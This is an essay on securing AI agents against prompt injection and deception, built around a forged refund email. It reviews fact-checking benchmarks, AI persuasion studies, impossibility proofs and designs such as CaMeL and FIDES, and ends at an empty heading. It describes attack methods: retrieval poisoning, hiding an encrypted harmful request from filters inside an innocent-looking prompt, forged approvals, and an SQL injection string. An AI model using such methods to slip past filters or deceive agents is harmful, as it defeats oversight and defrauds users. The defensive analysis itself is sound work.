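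Akhtar and colleagues report that the 2025 winner scored 33.2%. The drop to about half the earlier winning score reflects changes to the competition rather than an equal decline in the technology. The organisers had collected newer claims, changed how they scored evidence, and allowed only openly available models that could run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's own report, gives old and new scores for the same systems. The winner had 41% on the old measure and 33% on the new one, while a rival called EFC had 49% and 20%, so EFC would have finished ahead on the old measure. The 2026 competition, described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), uses claims that combine pictures and text, so its results do not continue the series.

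Scores are higher when only the verdict is graded. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the news agency AFP's published guidelines into instructions that a fact-checking agent can consult while it works. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model, accuracy on 491 AVeriTeC claims rose from 73.9% to 76.9%, the best result in their comparison. Most of the improvement across their tests came from the advice on finding evidence, which fits what Wineburg and McGrew saw in human fact-checkers.

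An accuracy of 76.9% is only about 16 percentage points higher than a program would get by always answering "refuted", because about 61% of the claims in that set are false. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that somebody already doubts, whereas most of what arrives in an office inbox is true. A system that leans towards disbelief can therefore do well on AVeriTeC but reject many honest emails. The 2025 winner earned credit for 40% of the refuted claims but only 18% of the supported ones.

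The systems did worst on claims labelled "not enough evidence". In the 2025 competition, none earned credit for more than 10% of these claims. The public web usually contains no evidence about an honest refund request, so a fact-checking agent that can search only the web should give it this label.

### What poor evidence does

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fact-checking depends on the evidence by giving the same model different evidence. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on claims from AVeriTeC and from ClimateCheck, a collection of climate claims from social media.

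| Evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 received | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from one word-matching search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Passages from up to two rounds of search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Evidence that human annotators had chosen | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The samples are small, and on AVeriTeC the difference between no evidence and the annotators' evidence is only four claims. But the fall from 81.0% to 38.1% is 27 claims out of 63, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of that fall may reflect reasonable caution. A model that reads irrelevant passages may answer that the evidence is insufficient, which counts as a mistake if the fact-checkers found the claim false.

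The model was given only the claim, and it probably scored 81.0% because it had memorised many of the answers. The AVeriTeC claims date from August 2023 or earlier, so Anthropic's training text may well have included fact-checks of them. Such memorisation helps against old rumours, but not with judging whether a department head gave an approval this morning.

The passages in this experiment were poor, but nobody had tampered with them. An attacker can deliberately make passages worse. Schlichtkrull concedes that attackers may plant false material in the sources a fact-checking system consults, or word their claims to fool popular systems. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, attacked programs that answer questions from a large collection of documents. They added five texts for each question to a collection of millions and got the false answer they wanted about 90% of the time.

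Schlichtkrull describes a partial defence by Xiang and colleagues for cases in which the attacker controls only some of the retrieved passages. It guarantees that the planted passages cannot hide the information in the others. The model may still treat the planted passages as true, particularly if they outnumber the others. A fact-checking agent judges untrusted content by reading other untrusted content, so the reliability of its verdict depends on its ability to find sources that the attacker did not write.

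### Claims of superhuman fact-checking

The best-known claim that software had surpassed people at fact-checking comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper describes SAFE, a system that splits a long answer into individual facts and then uses a language model to check each one with Google searches. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE agreed with paid human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the annotators in 19.

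The first version of the paper called this performance superhuman. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, objected that crowd workers are a poor substitute for expert fact-checkers, and a later version claims only that such systems can outperform crowdsourced annotators. The comparison was also uneven, because the annotators had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web. SAFE may have done better largely because it had more information, in which case the result is weak evidence of better judgement.

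AVeriTeC cannot settle whether a system is better than fact-checkers, because it treats their verdicts as correct. A system that noticed a fact-checker's mistake would lose a point for it. Such mistakes are probably not rare. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 apparent errors by fact-checking systems on four benchmarks. Both reviewers attributed 38% of them to a wrong label or to a question that the guidelines left open. (The reviewers were themselves language models and agreed with each other only moderately, so the figure is rough.)

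Recent work on real claims has reached more modest conclusions than the first SAFE paper. Chen and colleagues write that the best fact-checking agents are still worse than human experts at finding evidence and using it to judge claims.

A fair test of whether models judge truth better than people would give both the same messages, tools and time. It would also use claims whose truth the experimenters know independently, such as a batch of refund requests in which they had invented half the approvals. None of these studies runs such a test. The result could easily vary by task, since a model may be better than a clerk at noticing that two invoices contradict each other but worse at guessing which colleague would know the answer.

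### AI that out-persuades debating champions

There is much better evidence that AI can exceed people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom discussed a British policy question by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had researched the issues for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

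The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When restricted to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. The restriction also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the study's groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

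People being persuaded hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An automated fact-checker measured accuracy, and its errors may have hidden some of the relationship. The result still supports the third premise for people in a conversation who have no particular reason to investigate.

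It is much weaker evidence about how easily a model can be deceived. All the targets were people, and they were probably swayed because claims arrived faster than anyone could weigh them. That should matter less to software that can look up all 37 claims. But models have weaknesses that people lack, such as mistaking a stranger's text for their user's. A model's skill at persuading also doesn't show how easily others can persuade it.

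The experiments mostly measured opinions about policy, which are quite different from belief in a specific false statement about a payment. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That is reassuring about politics, but payment fraud can succeed even if the effect fades, because a deceived assistant needs to believe the lie only until the money has gone.

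### Whether more capable models are harder to deceive

OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human, but adds that using such a model is not always feasible or worth the cost. Schlichtkrull found that larger models were often no better at rejecting misleading documents. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the smallest passed along 78.3% of the documents, the middle one 90.0% and the largest 95.0%. Claude Opus 4 passed along 65.0% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 61.7%, a difference of two documents. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model did better than the smaller one, with 73.3% for Pro and 93.3% for Flash. Schlichtkrull suggests that reasoning and telling what is trustworthy may be separate skills.

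His data can't establish that, because the test included no true documents. The smallest Llama model may have been better at recognising deception, or just less likely to include anything. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Pavlíček and colleagues come closer to measuring judgement alone. They gave several models the same 300 AVeriTeC claims with the same evidence, which mixed the annotators' material with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and a rough measure of size) judged 186 claims correctly, compared with 156 for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger models declined to decide far more often, and were no more accurate when they did decide. Taking the majority of five answers from the 9-billion-parameter model raised its total to 196.

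Whether that makes the larger model worse depends on what happens when it declines. In a fact-checking competition, a missing verdict is a lost point. When an assistant passes undecided refund requests to a person, declining only adds some delay, so a model that declines readily may be safer there. When the researchers removed all the relevant evidence, the models and multi-step procedures they tested still gave a verdict on 7 to 14% of claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct answers from memory.

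Some evidence also supports OpenAI's position. Pavlíček and colleagues cite work showing that language models tend to conform to answers they are shown, but less so as they get larger. The recent gains against prompt injection are weaker support, because OpenAI's came after training against an automated attacker and may not reflect general ability.

OpenAI's expectation and Schlichtkrull's finding are compatible. OpenAI compares the best a model could do with a human, who may be easy to beat, while Schlichtkrull compares existing models with one another. A future model could be far better than a person at resisting deception and still make too many mistakes to control payments.

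Schlichtkrull's results by subject suggest where greater ability would help. Claude Sonnet 4 passed on none of the ten misleading health documents but all ten of the fraudulent charity appeals. On average, the 19 models passed on 75.0% of the health documents and 99.5% of the charity appeals. Developers train models to be careful about medical matters, which may explain part of the difference. But a false medical claim can also contradict what a model has learned, while an appeal from an invented charity need not contradict anything. A more capable model will know more medicine, but it still won't have heard of a newly invented charity. It would have to look the charity up, and Schlichtkrull points out that donations peak immediately after a disaster, often before anyone has published reliable information about who is collecting the money.

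## Cases in which no judge could know

A judge can be wrong about a claim because it mishandles the evidence or because it lacks evidence. A more capable judge would do better than a clerk who overlooks that an invoice doesn't add up. But when the clerk has only one email about a private conversation, a more capable judge would do better only if something in the email, or something it already knew, indicated whether the email was true.

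The argument for superhuman judgement rests on the assumption that the obstacle is a lack of ability. When the obstacle is missing evidence, more ability does not help, but a judge of ordinary competence may do well once somebody supplies the evidence. Researchers have proved several limits on what defences can do, but these do not all concern the same obstacle.

### What makes an action appropriate

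The result most relevant to the refund email comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. They define when an agent's action is right by adapting *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy from Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of its setting, not that it stays secret. Taxpayers lose no privacy when they tell the tax authority what they earn, but a friend who passes on the details of someone's troubled marriage breaks a norm.

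As Nissenbaum (2019) explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, a full description of such a norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information may flow. Her theory covers personal information, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend it to actions by treating an action as a flow from whoever requests it, through the agent, to whoever it affects.

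| Parameter | Question about an agent's action | Answer for the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | A colleague, or somebody posing as one |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company, since it is paying |
| Information type | What does the request ask for? | A payment of 400 euros |
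| Transmission principle | What authority permits it? | The department head's approval |

Many attacks that look unrelated then share one structure, in which the attacker supplies a false value for one of the parameters and the action would be appropriate if that value were true. Text that imitates a system message gives a false sender. A refund email with an invented approval can be accurate about everything except the transmission principle.

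An agent that gets all five parameters right must still decide whether the action is legitimate, and attackers can exploit that decision too. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company might lose the account. Confirming the meeting serves the user if this claim is true, but the same claim is an attack if the sender invented it.

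Nissenbaum objects to defining privacy as stopping the flow of information, and the same objection applies to agents. An assistant that never pays refunds breaks the company's norm whenever the department head really has approved one.

### Two situations that look the same

Suppose in one situation the department head has approved the refund and the colleague emails the assistant to say so. In another, nobody has approved it and an attacker sends an email that looks identical. The assistant's other information is the same in both situations, including its memory, its earlier exchanges and the results of any checks it has made.

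Call all of this information the observation, *o*. It consists of what the assistant has verified and what it has not. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant pays when it observes *o*. Since *o* is the same in both situations, so is *p*. In the attack, the assistant wrongly pays with probability *p*. In the honest case, it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p*. Therefore:

P(pay, given the attack) + P(refuse, given the honest request) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

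If the assistant pays with probability *p* = 0.9, it pays nine attackers in ten and refuses one honest traveller in ten. If *p* is lowered to 0.1, it pays one attacker in ten and refuses nine honest travellers in ten. The two error probabilities always add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. An assistant that always responds to the same observation in the same way either pays every attacker or refuses every honest traveller. The proof doesn't depend on the assistant's intelligence, so it applies equally to a language model, a clerk and a superhuman judge.

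If the assistant can check a trusted register of approvals, its observations differ between the two cases, because the register contains an entry for 400 euros in the honest case but not in the attack. The theorem then no longer applies, and the assistant can avoid both errors by always paying when it finds the entry and never paying otherwise.

The register must be accurate, though, and the attacker must be unable to write to it. If an attacker uses a forged receipt to obtain a real approval, the same problem occurs one step earlier, because the register then looks the same as it would if the receipt were genuine.

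The theorem does not imply that the assistant is wrong half the time. Suppose one in a hundred emails that look like this is an attack. An assistant that always pays is then wrong in 1% of cases, while one that pays with probability 0.9 is wrong in 10.8%, mostly because it refuses honest travellers. A judge with a good idea of how common attacks are can therefore keep its overall error rate low. But the assistant that always pays also pays every attacker, and attackers who discover this can send more emails. (Whether a company can live with a 1% error rate also depends on how much money each error costs.)

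### What the theorem leaves open

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies if an honest situation and a feasible attack give the agent the same observation, and they do not claim that such a pair exists in every deployment. A feasible attack changes only inputs the attacker controls and does not contradict anything the agent has verified. They also show that if some such pair remains whichever of the available checks the agent uses, no choice of checks will remove the trade-off everywhere.

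They argue, without claiming to prove it, that these pairs will become more common as agents become fully autonomous. Attackers can invent an unlimited range of stories, and each verification method covers only some of them. This is plausible for an assistant that handles all of an executive's email, but less so for one that only processes refunds, because the company can list in advance the few facts that matter.

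The theorem also takes the norm as given, and changing the norm can remove the problem. An email claiming approval creates the dilemma if the norm is to pay whenever the department head has approved. If the norm is instead to pay only what the register lists, paying without an entry is wrong whether or not the department head approved, so the assistant can follow the norm perfectly without knowing whether the email is true.

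Changing the action can have the same effect, for instance if the assistant only shows the email to the user. A company can therefore keep the theorem from applying by choosing rules and actions that do not depend on claims its agent cannot verify. But an honest traveller may then have to wait until somebody updates the register or reads the email.

### Cues that a better judge might notice

Someone who thinks a defence needs superhuman judgement can object that a forged email always differs slightly from a real one. The attacker might use a phrase the colleague never uses, or mention a hotel that was closed that week. A superhuman judge might notice details like these that a clerk would miss.

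If the emails do differ, the theorem does not apply, so it does not show that superhuman judgement is useless. How much it could help depends on how many cues the attacker leaves. Suppose 30% of forged requests contain a slip that never appears in an honest request, and the rest are indistinguishable from honest ones. A judge that misses the slips still has two error probabilities that add up to 1. A judge that spots every slip can refuse those requests and pay all the others. It then never refuses an honest traveller and pays 70% of the forgeries, so its error probabilities add up to 0.7.

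No judge can get the total below 0.7 using the same emails. More generally, the lowest possible total is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the *total variation distance* between honest and forged messages, a standard statistical measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if the two kinds of message are equally likely to take any given form, and 1 if they never take the same form. Additional evidence can lower this limit, whereas greater ability can only bring a judge closer to it.

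Whether an attacker can remove every cue depends a good deal on who the attacker is. A stranger impersonating a colleague can use a language model to help imitate the colleague's style, but may not know that the colleague was in the office all week, and cannot produce a valid cryptographic signature without the colleague's key. The assistant can detect these errors only if it can see the calendar or check the signature, so detection again depends on evidence. With those checks in place, a judge of ordinary ability could catch the forgery.

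An attacker who gets feedback needs to remove only the cues that the target judge notices. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive attack, some emails quoted a forged message from the user, dated after a restriction the user had set, so that the restriction appeared out of date. A more capable judge would make this trial and error take more time and resources.

A dishonest colleague can deceive a judge much more easily than a stranger can. Suppose the colleague really made the trip, writes from the usual account and lies only about the approval. Lying might subtly affect the wording, but the colleague can avoid that by copying last month's honest request and changing the date and amount.

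The email may also contain no lie. Suppose somebody posing as the department head phones the colleague and says the refund is approved. The colleague believes the caller and emails the assistant, so even a perfect lie detector would pass the email.

These cases support the third premise of the argument, that attackers can produce falsehoods competent humans cannot recognise. But they count against the argument's conclusion, because a superhuman reader of the same email could not recognise the falsehood either. Superhuman ability would matter only for forgeries that contain cues too subtle for a competent human to notice and that no ordinary check could expose.

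### Filters with less computing time than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove a result about filters that read a user's prompt and decide whether to pass it to a language model. The filter in their proof fails because it has too little computing time, so the result does not prove that defenders need superhuman judges, though people could easily think it does.

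The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a calculation that is quick to set up but slow to solve. In Rivest, Shamir and Wagner's 1996 version, the puzzle's creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, picks a starting number *r*, and asks for the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*. Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times. Extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

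For example, suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so *n* is 77, and that *r* is 2 and *t* is 10. A solver who knows only *n* starts from 2 and squares ten times, dividing by 77 and keeping the remainder each time, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut by calculating (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The exponent, 2¹⁰ or 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴, which is also 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a large *t*, so the shortcut saves a great deal of work.

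An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts the request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together form a string of bits that looks random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle.
2. The attacker takes a language model that writes ordinary prompts. Such a model normally uses random bits to choose among likely next words, and the attacker supplies the prepared string instead. The result reads like any other prompt.
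3. The model that receives the prompt works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle cannot reliably tell this prompt from an innocent one. It can stop all such prompts only by rejecting innocent ones as well. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that attackers can exploit in this way, and that no filter running much faster than the model can prevent it. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. Ball and colleagues justify assuming a faster filter by pointing out that if a filter were as powerful as the model, a developer could use it in place of the model.

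The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues built theirs to recover and solve hidden puzzles, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses that look artificial in theory have sometimes become real attacks, such as the theft of more than 60 million dollars from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a reason for caution, but not evidence that today's models decode hidden puzzles. In a milder and more realistic version of the problem, a large model might understand an instruction written in a cipher that the small detector screening its input cannot decode.

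The theorem compares a filter with the model it protects, not with humans. The model succeeds where the filter fails because it does more computation, which doesn't make it a better judge of whether a department head approved a refund. The hidden text is a request and need not contain any false claim. The theorem is also about prompts from a user who wants harmful output, whereas a refund email comes from a third party. If an email assistant ran on the specially built model, a stranger could presumably hide instructions in an email in the same way.

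Ball and colleagues also consider filters that have plenty of computing time but lack a secret key shared by the attacker and the model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such filter with a realistic amount of computing power can recognise the harmful prompts. In the simplest version, the attacker and the model use a random key once, to hide a single prompt, and even unlimited computing power would be essentially useless to the filter. Here again the filter lacks evidence, namely the key.

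Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They prove that harmful outputs can escape a filter, even one that runs for longer than the model, but they note that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. This leaves room for structural defence. For example, a reference monitor that refuses payments to accounts missing from an approved list only has to compare account numbers, so it does not need to recognise a disguised harm.

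### Defences that rewrite the prompt

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) also proves a narrower result than its title suggests. The result covers defences that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it, leave safe prompts unchanged, and are *continuous*, meaning that they rewrite similar prompts in similar ways. No such defence can make every prompt safe if the possible prompts form a connected space with no gaps.

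A simple case shows why. Prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 by how dangerous they are, and only those below 0.5 are safe. The defence leaves safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Since it cannot make sudden jumps, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, although 0.5 is not safe. A single borderline prompt may not matter much, but Bhatt and colleagues show that, under further assumptions about how steeply danger rises near the threshold, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe.

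A defence that blocks some prompts makes the kind of jump that the proof excludes. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem does not cover blocklists, output filters, human review or better model training. It therefore does not apply to an assistant that holds every refund request until a person confirms it.

### Cohen's proof about computer viruses

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus.

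Cohen had already given the proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). Suppose a perfect detector exists, and a program runs it on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the detector labels the program a virus, the program does nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the detector labels it harmless, it infects other programs. The detector is wrong either way, so no perfect detector can exist.

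A detector cannot reliably identify viruses by watching what programs do, because viruses use the same services as legitimate software. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself even fits Cohen's definition of a virus. Cohen also points out that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, but no detector can catch every possible virus. One of his example viruses marks infected files with the line 1234567, and a detector that looks for this line stops working if somebody changes the marker to 123456.

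An attacker who rewrites an email until it gets past an assistant is doing much the same thing. Cohen's viruses also resemble prompt injection in using powers that their victims legitimately hold. In each of five trials on a Unix system, his virus gained full system rights in under an hour. He designed it to use only the sharing that the system's security policy allowed, not programming errors.

But the proof does not apply to the refund email. It requires a program that can run the detector and change its behaviour in response. An email cannot do that, and the assistant's conclusion does not affect whether the department head approved the refund. Cohen's detector has the complete program and still fails, because no general method can work out what every program will do. The assistant, by contrast, can fail because the email lacks the deciding fact, which one entry in a register may supply.

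Cohen's result also rules out only perfect detection of all viruses. Detectors that make some mistakes are still possible and can be useful. As Evans (2017) puts it in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Nor does the result suggest that defenders need a superhuman detector, because the same contradiction would arise for any supposedly perfect detector, however capable.

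### The isolation that Cohen proposed

Before turning to detection, Cohen's 1987 paper considers ways to limit how far viruses can spread. He identified three conditions that together allow a virus to reach a whole system: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and the system can run any information as a program. He concluded that isolating users from one another, which removes the first condition, was the only provably safe policy at the time, but he called it unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same complaint about agents that disregard everything strangers write.

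Cohen considered less drastic options, such as labelling information with integrity levels and giving every result the lowest level among its inputs. These labels tend to sink over time, until very little counts as trusted. Cohen suggested that testing and verification should be able to raise them again, as endorsement does in an agent. He also reports that tracking information flow exactly is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in all cases. Practical systems therefore have to overestimate what untrusted data has influenced, and Cohen warns that this pushes them back towards isolation.

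Another option was to limit what a system can do with the information it receives. If a mail program can only display files, a hostile message cannot alter anything through it. This works against viruses, but information can still get out through the user, a route Cohen deliberately set aside. The user may believe a false claim on the screen and release the money by hand.

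## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the actions

Unlike a mail program that only displays messages, an agent has to act, so its designers usually aim for a less drastic restriction. The agent may pay bills and send email, but text from strangers should not affect which of these protected actions it takes.

The strict form of this property is *non-interference*. Let *t* stand for everything the user and operator supply, *u* for the untrusted content the agent reads, and A(*t*, *u*) for the list of protected actions it then takes, including details such as the payee and the amount. The agent satisfies non-interference if, for every *t* and any two pieces of untrusted content *u* and *u′*:

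A(*t*, *u*) = A(*t*, *u′*)

(Language models can respond differently to the same text, so for a real agent each side would give the probability of every possible list of actions.) In the refund case, the assistant would make the same payments if somebody replaced the email with a newsletter, a forged approval or a hidden order to pay.

An agent with this property does not need to be good at judging truth, at least for its protected actions. The payments do not depend on the email, so neither a convincing lie nor a clumsy command in it can change them. But genuine requests cannot change them either, so most practical systems let untrusted content influence some protected actions, and for those actions it matters again whether the content is true.

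### Integrity levels

Many of these systems follow rules from Biba's 1970s integrity model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* applies two of those rules to agents. Under the first, a program that reads lower-integrity data drops to the level of that data. Under the second, no program may change anything above its current level.

The assistant starts at the high level because it has read only its user's request and the operator's instructions. When it opens the refund email, it drops to the low level. Payments require the high level, so the assistant can no longer make one without an endorsement, whatever the email contains. Both rules are needed, because the rule about reading lowers the assistant's level and the rule about changing things stops it from making the payment at that level.

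The rules are simple to enforce but very restrictive. Agents read something untrusted in most tasks, and a single email blocks every later payment, even unrelated ones. Designers have therefore looked for ways to let an agent use untrusted content without letting that content reach the part that chooses the actions.

### How databases solved the problem

SQL injection is one attack that such a separation can prevent. Suppose a website looks up refunds by pasting the name a visitor types into the query `SELECT * FROM refunds WHERE name = '...'`. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row, so the database returns everyone's refunds.

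With a parameterised query, the developer sends the database a query with a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database works out the structure of the query before inserting that text as a value. The same attack now makes the database search for a person whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1`. Nothing in the system has to recognise the text as malicious. *Adaptive Evaluation* concludes that "detection lost and structure won", and finds the same pattern in the remedies for other attacks that mix data with commands.

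A parameterised query stops data from becoming a command, but it does not check whether the data is true. A visitor can still type somebody else's name, and a dishonest employee can still enter a false amount. The query therefore solves the original problem but would solve only part of the problem with the refund email.

This remedy is hard to apply to language models because people ask them to interpret the data. A database can compare two names character by character without understanding either, but a model that summarises an email has to understand it, using the same machinery it uses to understand the user's request. *Adaptive Evaluation* cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues showing that current models maintain no usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably creates one. That fits David C's doubt that models will ever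 get an equivalent of the parameterised query. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports his conclusion that defenders should concentrate on reducing the impact of attacks, since they may never fully prevent them.

If one model cannot keep the two apart, a developer can use two models and put the boundary between them.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed such a design. A *privileged* model can use tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a *quarantined* model that has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes material between the two models.

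One of Willison's examples is a user who asks an assistant to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email. The request might go through these steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email under a name, such as EMAIL-1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for the action items in EMAIL-1. The controller has the quarantined model extract them and stores the answer as ITEMS-1.
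4. The privileged model tells the controller to add ITEMS-1 to the to-do list.

If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. It can at most put nonsense into ITEMS-1. The privileged model could delete the mailbox, but it never receives the order. As with a parameterised query, the email can only supply a value in a request whose structure is already fixed.

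However, a wrong value in a gap can do a lot of damage. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the quarantined model takes Bob's address from meeting notes that an attacker has edited. The document goes to the attacker even though the privileged model chose the right actions, because the pattern does not control where the data goes.

### CaMeL

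CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), the system by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds that control. Willison welcomed it partly because it addressed a flaw in his own pattern, and Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought it an important advance. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request, without any emails or documents, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
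2. An interpreter runs the program one step at a time. It stores the results of tool calls as variables and does not show their contents to the privileged model.
3. When a step requires somebody to understand a text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value for the next step.
4. Every value carries *capabilities*, which are tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
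5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these tags with a policy. It can then let the call proceed, block it or ask the user, as TechSpot explains.

The refund email shows how much depends on the request. If the user has asked for a summary of the latest email, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this email", email)
show_user(summary)
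```

The program contains no payment, and the email cannot add one. Its sender may have invented the department head's approval, hidden a command in white text or written the most persuasive message in history, and the interpreter will still run these three lines. For this request, CaMeL achieves non-interference for payments. (The sender can still influence the summary.)

Now suppose the user has asked the assistant to pay all approved refunds in the inbox:

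```
for email in get_unread_emails():
    refund = quarantined_model("Approved refund? Account? Amount?", email)
    if refund.approved:
        pay(refund.account, refund.amount)
```

This time the program contains a payment, and the email supplies the account, the amount and the claim that somebody approved it. The sender still cannot make the assistant forward the mailbox or delete a file, because neither action is in the program. But the sender can trigger the payment and, without a separate spending limit, could trigger it ten times by sending ten emails. Non-interference has failed, so preventing unauthorised payments depends entirely on the policy.

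If a policy allows payments whose account or amount came from an email, people who lie in their emails will get paid. If it blocks all such payments, nobody gets a refund. It can also require the user's approval, but then the user has to judge the claim. Alternatively, the developer can change the program to take approved refunds from the expense system and use the email only as a reminder to look there.

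Even if the account and the amount both came from the company's own staff records, the line `if refund.approved` would still let the email determine whether the payment happens. A policy that examined only those two values would miss this influence. Security researchers call it an *implicit flow* when data influences an action without appearing in it. A policy meant to keep untrusted content from causing payments has to cover the conditions that lead to a payment as well as its details.

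### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before any model has read the email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead lets the planning model choose each step after seeing the result of the last, and relies on labels to keep this safe.

FIDES gives every message, tool result and argument an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted. Anything it computes from several pieces of data is labelled untrusted if any of them was. A second label records who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora another, then only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

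The planning model's conversation also has labels. When a tool returns something that would lower the conversation's integrity, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see when an email arrived but only a placeholder for its body, which it can pass to another tool without reading the body. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context, which allows more flexible control over the flow of information.

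Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. The strictest policy allows a protected action only if both the decision to take it and all its details came from trusted sources. A more permissive policy for email might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message, so the agent could send a colleague a summary of a web page.

Sometimes the agent cannot choose its next step without learning something about the untrusted content. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one requests a meeting. The planning model can have a quarantined model answer yes or no, and FIDES adds the answer's type to the answer's label. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted paragraph, because a single bit is unlikely to contain an instruction. A second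 query puts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), which applies several such designs to ten kinds of agent, includes a similar idea. In an example Willison describes, an agent must find the month's invoices among a set of files and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant, so a malicious file can do little beyond getting sent to accounts.

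Restricting untrusted text to a single yes-or-no answer tightly limits prompt injection, because an attacker cannot fit a long list of commands into one bit. But it does little to stop a lie. If the assistant asks whether the department head approved a refund, an attacker who wants the refund needs only a false yes. The labels, as Costa and colleagues define them, also do not count how many bits have got through, so a conversation with twenty untrusted yes-or-no answers has the same label as a conversation with one.

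### Results on AgentDojo

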